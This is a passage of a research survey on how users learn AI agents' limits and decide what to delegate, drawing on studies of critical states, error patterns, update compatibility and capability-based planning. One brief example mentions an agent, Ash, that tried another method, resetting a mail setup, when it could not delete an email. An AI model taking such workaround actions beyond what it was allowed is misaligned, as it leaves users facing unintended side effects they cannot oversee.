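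Choosing the better of two agents is also easier than predicting what either will do. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that one agent may be far better overall and still have a similar summary to the other, because both act alike in the most important states. The states in a summary are also selected using the agent's own Q-values, and a bad agent's Q-values may fail to identify the states where its choice matters.

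### Critical states, and the errors people overlook

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the value of the best action with the average value instead of the lowest, and calls a state critical if the difference is above a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent has four possible moves with values 10, 10, 10 and 0. The difference between best and worst is 10, although three of the four moves are equally good, while the difference between best and average is only 2.5. If the values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, the difference between best and average rises to 7.5, because the agent has to find the one right move.

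Users then see which states the agent treats as critical and what it does in them. For example, a self-driving car that brakes hard for an empty crossing has learned something wrong, and a passenger can notice this from the description before getting in.

The first of two experiments tested whether people notice errors in a set of critical states. It had 72 participants in six groups and used Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game. One group read only that the agent won 95% of its games. The other groups saw sets of critical states, one correct and the rest with an error the researchers planted. People who saw the agent make a wrong move trusted it significantly less than people who saw the correct set. But when the set left out an important situation, trust ratings didn't fall significantly. Participants may have assumed that the agent could handle the missing situation.

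A written description is probably open to the same problem. Readers may spot a statement that looks wrong but may not notice that one is missing, so the writer should list the situations that nobody tested.

The second experiment compared two driving programs with 60 participants. The programs crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the weaker one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group saw ten critical states for each program, another saw random states, and the third watched a one-minute drive. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to take control in new situations. Only the participants who had seen critical states said they were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker program (*p* = 0.001). They also reported more trust in the better program, but that difference was not statistically significant.

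Agents built on language models don't normally come with Q-values for their actions. A tester could instead pick recordings by hand, such as ones showing what the agent does just before a step it can't undo, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Showing what failed and why

Users also learn from failures, provided they can tell what went wrong, which Operator's users couldn't when it froze.

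Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, looked for a way to make a robot's failures easier to understand. Their simulated robot faced five tasks it couldn't complete, such as lifting a cup that was too heavy. It gripped the cup and raised its elbow, as if lifting, while its hand stayed where it was. The software calculated such movements by having the elbow, shoulder and base copy the motion the hand would have made. The robot repeated the attempt three times. For comparison, a second version of the robot only moved back and returned to the point of failure, also three times.

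Half of the 120 participants saw each version. When they ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the expressive movement put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. That group also understood the cause better, giving the correct one of five possible causes an average rank of 2.0, compared with 3.0 for the others. An average close to 1 was unlikely because another of the causes, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also a reasonable answer.

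The method works only when the robot's hand can't move any further. It can't show that the robot has misread its camera images. Participants also didn't have to predict how the robot would do on a different task, so it's unclear whether they learned anything general about its abilities.

For a software agent, the obvious equivalent is an error message that includes both the goal and the obstacle, such as "I tried to open the presentation site, but it blocks automated visitors." The user would then learn a real precondition for the task when they need to know it. But the agent has to know the cause, and a confident wrong explanation could be worse than none.

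### How simple a pattern of errors has to be

People can learn an agent's limits from experience if its errors follow a simple enough rule. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid, on average, only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

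Players couldn't judge the objects on their own, so to do well they had to work out when Marvin was wrong, for example whenever the object was a small circle. One player first learned to reject Marvin's verdicts on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. This player made most of the wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds, before realising that colour didn't matter.

The researchers varied the pattern of errors, with 25 players for each variation:

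- **Two rules instead of one.** Scores were lower when Marvin was wrong about, say, red squares *or* small circles than when it was wrong about only one of these.
- **More features.** Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible properties that might matter.
- **Errors that only sometimes occur.** When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, and always right about the rest, players still improved, but found the pattern harder to learn.
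- **Errors on both sides of the rule.** When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of all others, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

The payments may partly explain the last result. With a 15% error rate, accepting a verdict earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players lost little by pressing the button every time. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have made learning look easier than it was.

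Nobody in this study received a description, so the results show what people can work out alone. The cafe robot's `pick-item` command would be hard to learn this way, because users would have to discover four preconditions from its failures. The command's entry lists them in four lines.

A description also has to be simple enough to remember. If an agent's true limits are complicated, a slightly too cautious rule such as "don't use it for bookings with more than one traveller" may lead to better decisions than an exact rule with six exceptions, although users will miss some tasks the agent could have done. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people might cope with a more complex pattern of errors if they had a running record of them. This record could appear next to the box where users type their requests.

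*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers should test for such patterns and tell users how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. There is still little evidence about which patterns people handle best. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When a better version makes results worse

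An update that makes an agent more accurate can still leave users worse off, because they go on trusting the agent with tasks it no longer gets right. Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks, with the same payments as in Marvin's game. The old version gets 80 right, and the user knows exactly which 80. The new version gets 90 right, but 5 of its 10 errors are on tasks the user has learned to trust it with.

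| | Old version | New version, old beliefs | New version, accurate new description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Answers the user accepts | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $2.20 | $3.60 |

After the update, the agent completed ten more tasks correctly, but the user earned a dollar less than before. With an accurate new description, the user would have earned 40 cents more than before.

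*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the earlier version. One measure of compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that remain correct, which in this example is 75 out of 80, or 94%. In tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, existing training methods didn't produce compatible updates. The researchers propose a training method that penalises new errors, so that developers can trade some accuracy for compatibility.

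Most users can't retrain the agent they use, so they have to rely on information about what it can and cannot do. For existing users, release notes should start with any task that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. They usually start with what the new version does better.

### Trust without understanding

A description can also make people trust an agent more without helping them predict when it will fail, which would be harmful if they already expect too much of it. The Irvine dissertation found that people judged another person's ability at a task accurately, but consistently overestimated an AI agent's performance at the same task.

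Two of the experiments above give some reason for concern. In the driving study, people who had seen critical states were less likely to take control from either program, including the weaker one. In the study of robot failures, participants rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate than the other version, although both failed at the same tasks. Their preference may be reasonable, since a robot that shows why it is stuck is easier to help, but they would be wrong to expect it to succeed more often.

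The driving study also shows that trust and understanding can rise together, because the same people distinguished more clearly between the two programs. A tester can separate the two effects by comparing how often people hand over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Suppose that, without a description, people hand over 60% of both. If a description raises both figures to 80%, it has only made people more trusting. If people instead hand over 80% of the tasks the agent can do and 30% of those it can't, they have learned something about its limits.

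Testers can also give some participants a description with a planted error, as Huang and colleagues did with Pong, or a description of a different agent. If these participants trust the agent as much as those who read the correct description, they were persuaded by the description's appearance rather than its content. This danger is a good reason to test descriptions before publishing them. It is a weak reason to withhold them, because people without a description still form beliefs about the agent.

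### "Button-pushing explorers"

Teaching people one general idea about how agents work would take much less effort than describing every agent. In a 2026 article from The Conversation, reprinted by the South African website Stuff, two cognitive psychologists propose that people think of agents as "button-pushing explorers". The idea comes from programs that learned to play Atari games by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Such a program can get very good at a game without understanding it as a person would, and what it learns depends on what earns a reward.

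The psychologists are responding to a real problem. One of their students believed that an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic read and approved every response, and another said of AI, "It's magic." The new image at least prepares people for an agent that tries unexpected ways to reach a goal. Someone who thought of Ash this way might have foreseen that it would look for another method when it couldn't delete an email.

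But they couldn't have learned from the image that resetting the mail setup would leave the message on the provider's server. The image gives a general expectation of how agents behave, but no conditions, side effects or probabilities for a particular agent.

It may also lead people to underestimate current agents. The Atari programs improved over a great many attempts, and the article argues that today's agents likewise need to try many actions before they make progress. But an agent built on a language model does most of its learning before anyone uses it. Many of the newcomers in the Carnegie Mellon study got a usable holiday plan or set of slides from an agent, which they might not have asked for if they had expected long trial and error.

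The article reports no test of whether the image improves people's predictions. An experiment could give one group the image, a second group a capability description and a third group both, and then ask all three what a particular agent will do next. The image might be most useful in situations that the description doesn't cover.

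## Deciding what to delegate with a capability model

Someone who can predict what an agent will do still has to decide whether to delegate a task to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a sequence of decisions that includes matching the task to an agent's capabilities and assessing the risk. A capability model, the full set of an agent's capability descriptions, provides much of the information needed to make these decisions.

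### From a request to a decision

Suppose a waiter wants the cafe robot to bring a soda can from the red table to the counter. The decision takes five steps:

1. Check whether the robot's known capabilities add up to the task. Moving to the table, picking up the can, moving back and placing it on the counter do. Nothing in the model wipes a table, so a request to clean up a spill would stop here.
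2. Check the preconditions as things stand now. If the robot is holding a plate, it has to put the plate down first. If its battery is flat, a person has to recharge it, because none of its commands will.
3. Estimate the chance that the whole plan succeeds, including any retries.
4. List the side effects, what each would cost, and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Delegate the task, delegate it under supervision, or refuse.

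A planning program can do the first three steps and list the possible side effects, but a person has to judge how serious each one would be. The first step can also change how much work the job involves. For example, a waiter might ask for two cans at once, but `pick-item` requires an empty arm, so the robot has to make two trips and risks a flat battery on each.

### When a risky command is worth using

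Each attempt at `pick-item` succeeds with probability 0.7, drains the battery with probability 0.2 and changes nothing with probability 0.1, in which case the robot can try again. If *P* is the chance that it eventually holds the can, then

*P* = 0.7 + 0.1 × *P*, so *P* = 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 7/9, or about 78%.

In the other 2/9 of cases, about 22%, the battery goes flat first. For simplicity, we assume that moving and placing always work.

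Let *V* be the value of a delivered can to the waiter and *C* the loss from a flat battery, including the time someone spends recharging the robot and fetching the can. The average gain from delegating is 7/9 × *V* − 2/9 × *C*, which is positive only if *C* is less than 3.5 times *V*. A single attempt has the same limit (0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5). Retrying therefore increases the average gain from a task worth delegating, but it doesn't change which tasks are worth delegating.

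A waiter who assumes that the command always works has no reason to ask about the battery. If a delivered can is worth $1 and a flat battery costs $5, this waiter expects to gain $90 from 90 requests, but on average the robot will deliver 70 cans and its battery will go flat 20 times, for a loss of $30.

Supervision can change the result. Suppose that someone standing by with a spare battery costs 20 cents per can and cuts the cost of a flat battery to $1:

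| Choice | Average result per can |
|---|---|
| Delegate with nobody standing by | Loss of 33 cents |
| Delegate with somebody standing by | Gain of 36 cents |
| Refuse | 0 |

The helper is worth paying because they reduce the cost of a failure. If they only watched the battery go flat, paying them would add 20 cents to the loss. With other agents, a supervisor can prevent the harm entirely. Rabanser and colleagues note that moderate reliability may be enough for tools such as coding assistants, where a person reviews and approves the output before it takes effect. Such a review can't prevent harm if the agent sends an email before reporting it.

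The limit of 3.5 applies when each can is valued separately. If a customer will accept only a full order of three cans, the chance of delivering all three on one charge is (7/9)³, or 47%. Delegating the order is then worthwhile only if the loss from a flat battery is less than 0.89 times the value of the whole order.

The limit is also only as accurate as the probabilities. If the 20% comes from 10 flat batteries in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. With "no change" held at 10%, the limit could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 7. A waiter who loses three times the value of a can when the battery goes flat should get more test runs before deciding.

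### Failures with no acceptable price

The flat battery is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) distinguishes dead ends with a finite penalty from those with an infinite one.

Their example of a finite penalty for a dead end is a person who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a regular airline is much cheaper but involves a connection they might miss. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so they should take the airline. In general, the best plan has the lowest average cost, including the penalty for a dead end. The planner gives up as soon as continuing would cost at least as much, on average, as the penalty.

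For climbers on Mount Everest, a dead end means death. If death has an infinite penalty and every route carries some risk of it, every route has an infinite average penalty, so averages can't rank the routes. Kolobov and colleagues instead choose the plan with the highest chance of success and use penalties only to break ties.

This second rule ranks ways of attempting a task but doesn't determine whether to attempt it. If an agent might delete the only copy of a company's records, the owner can make a backup or not give the agent the task. With a backup, a deletion would cause a limited loss instead of an unacceptable one.

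### Situations nobody has tested

Suppose the vocabulary has a predicate for a dry floor, and all of the robot's successful pickups in testing were on dry floors. A pessimistic model lists a dry floor as a precondition and makes no prediction for wet floors. An optimistic model treats the floor as irrelevant until a failure suggests otherwise.

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) showed how to learn a cautious model from plans that had worked. Any plan that a planning program finds with such a model will succeed, but the program sometimes fails to find a plan when one exists. Under the rules in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021), one successful pickup on a wet floor is enough to remove a dry floor from the list of conditions the model requires for a pickup.

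Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keep both kinds of model and prove that, with enough examples, they become the same. Until then, each answers a different question. A plan from the cautious model will work. If even the hopeful model contains no plan, the agent cannot do the task. Together they sort requests into three groups:

| Cautious model | Hopeful model | What to do |
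|---|---|---|
| Has a plan | Has a plan | Go on to the costs and side effects |
| Has no plan | Has a plan | Test it first, or try it where a mistake is cheap |
| Has no plan | Has no plan | Refuse |

These guarantees assume that a command always has the same result in the same state, that the tester sees the whole state, and that a precondition is a plain list joined by "and". The last assumption matters because the cautious model relies on it to predict success in combinations of conditions that nobody has tried. Suppose pickups have worked on a dry floor by day and on a wet floor by night. Since the floor and the time of day both differed between the two cases, the model drops both conditions and predicts success on a dry floor at night.

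That inference is unsafe for an agent whose conditions can include "or". Bramblett and colleagues avoid it with a pessimistic model that accepts only the exact combinations that appeared in the tests. The stricter version suits agents based on language models, which can fail where a simple rule predicts success, as the grid agent did when it started near the key.

The cautious model is better when errors would do serious harm, although it will lead the user to turn down some tasks the agent could have done. The hopeful model makes sense when errors do little harm and can be reversed, because each failure shows the user where the model was wrong. Being cautious about new situations does not protect the user from rare outcomes that the tests missed in familiar ones.

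### Software that plans from a capability model

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) presents CGAP, an agent built around the first two steps of the procedure. CGAP starts from a catalog of tools and turns each into an entry that lists the tool's required inputs as preconditions and the outputs it may return as effects.

In one example, a user asks for Monday's forecast for Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's forecast for Nice. A language model turns the request into three goals, one per forecast. A forecast needs coordinates and a date, so a planning program puts a city lookup and a date lookup before the three forecasts. The plan records only that coordinates are available, not which city they belong to, so a language model adds a second city lookup and a second date lookup while the agent carries out the plan, for a total of seven calls. Software checks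 every call before it runs, and each input must come from the user's words, an earlier result or a preset default.

The researchers compared CGAP with a plain agent that chose its tools one call at a time, using four benchmarks. One of them, ToolSandbox, scores how closely an agent follows a task's expected milestones. The retail benchmark measures how often an agent correctly changes, cancels or returns a simulated customer's orders.

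| Language model | ToolSandbox, plain | ToolSandbox, CGAP | Retail, plain | Retail, CGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.3 | 81.2 | 47.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 83.1 | 33.3% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 | 86.3 | 64.9% | 73.7% |

Replacing the planning program with a language model lowered every score for the two open models by 4.4 to 16.8 points. For GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three, only the ToolSandbox score clearly fell. Today's best models are much stronger than GPT-5 mini and may gain less from a separate planner.

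Some ToolSandbox tasks depend on the state of a device. For instance, a phone can't send a message until its cellular service is on. On these tasks, the plain agent with gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8. It scored 79.6 when its instructions included notes describing the rules, and CGAP, which enforces the rules by blocking any call with an unmet condition, scored 98.4.

If the planner searches every reachable state and finds no plan, CGAP can report that the request is impossible with the tools as described. Such a message could have helped the newcomers who kept rewording requests for a frozen Operator. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how often CGAP reports this, and a missing line in the catalog could make a feasible request look impossible. CGAP also doesn't use probabilities, and it checks whether a call hit the right target only after the call has run, too late to undo a side effect. The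 application still has to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

### Explaining why a request is impossible

Someone planning factory production may need to know which condition failed and what would fix it. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff added a language model to the planning software for a modular production line in their laboratory (*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, 2026). The planning software either finds a sequence of machine operations or returns a set of conflicting conditions. The language model explains the result and may propose a change, which the user has to approve before the software tries again.

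| Kind of request | Cases | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Question about what the machines can do | 10 | 9 |
| Feasible production request | 4 | 4 |
| Infeasible request, to explain | 4 | 3 |
| Infeasible at first, to adapt until a plan exists | 5 | 5 |

In one infeasible request, a user asked for a hole 2 mm deep from a drill whose range was 5 to 10 mm, and named a station that didn't match the one available. The assistant explained both conflicts clearly and suggested a 5 mm hole, but that would make a different product from the one the user requested.

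Its proposal for the station was riskier. In two of five runs, it set the destination to the station where the part already was. The planner then found a valid plan that left out the transport the user had asked for. Approval protects users only if they compare the new plan with what they originally wanted. The researchers haven't yet tested the assistant with non-experts.

The assistant did better when a user reported a broken conveyor. After the user confirmed the change, the assistant removed the conveyor's entry from the model, and the planner found a route using other equipment.

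### Where the models come from

People wrote most of the models behind these systems. CGAP uses developers' tool descriptions, and the researchers wrote the rules about device states by hand. Engineers had already described the machines in the production line. In *From Capability Models to Automated Planning*, Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues (2026) likewise generated planning problems from engineers' standardised equipment files. They used these problems to compare four layouts of a laboratory production system without running any machines.

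A written capability model describes what someone believes the equipment does. If a drill has worn down and now reaches only 8 mm, the planner will keep scheduling holes 10 mm deep until someone corrects the file. Entries learned from tests could add what written models lack, especially probabilities and unexpected side effects.

Some robotics systems do plan from learned models. *SkillWrapper* chooses its practice runs to produce a mix of successes and failures, because comparing the two shows which conditions matter. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (2026) describes a system that learns two models from a robot's interactions. The system plans with one and uses the other to predict effects in finer detail, so it can discard a faulty plan before the robot moves.

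Better information doesn't guarantee better results, however. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 language models pass parts of their tasks to one another. Without profiles, they picked the model with the best test record for the relevant skill 14.2% of the time. The figure rose to 29.5% when they could look up profiles with measured success rates, but was only 7.5% with profiles that a person had compiled from developers' claims and public leaderboards.

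Average task quality barely changed in any of these conditions, probably in part because the models seldom delegated. Without profiles, they delegated 0.02 to 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark, so choosing a better helper could affect few results. The profiles also covered broad skills such as "numerical computation" and did not list preconditions or side effects. The experiment is therefore a weak test of full capability descriptions, but its result is a good reason to measure the quality of finished work as well as the choice of agent.

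### Which tasks justify a formal model

A user needs a formal model only of the tasks they plan to delegate, and many of those are limited in scope. Such a model can therefore be useful even though nobody can list the conditions and effects of everything a general-purpose agent might do on the open web.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. One team they interviewed used agents to prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, a job that recurs in much the same form. The participants were volunteers, and agents may run for longer now than they did in 2025. Ten steps on unfamiliar websites could also be harder to model than a hundred inside one company's database.

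Whether a capability model is worth building depends on how often the task recurs and how serious a failure is. Suppose a capability model takes 40 hours to build and prevents an average of one failure in every 50 tasks. It saves as much time as it took to build after 1,000 tasks if each failure takes two hours to clean up, or after 10 tasks if each takes 200 hours.

| Task | Formal model? | What to do |
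|---|---|---|
| Processing refunds in one shop's system | Yes | Model the whole task, which is bounded and repeated |
| Moving a company's customer records | Yes, for steps that change or delete data | Test those steps on a copy first |
| Planning one family holiday | Only for paying and cancelling | List the main conditions in prose and approve each payment |
| Summarising a few articles | No | Read the result |

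Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that it is better to skip the checks for tasks below a certain level of importance, uncertainty and length, because the overhead would outweigh the value of the task. For larger tasks whose results are hard to check, they recommend dividing the work until someone can verify each part.

A general-purpose agent can therefore have a formal model for a few of its actions and none for the rest. The holiday agent could search for hotels freely, while separate software blocks each payment until the dates, price and cancellation terms meet the conditions in the entry for paying.
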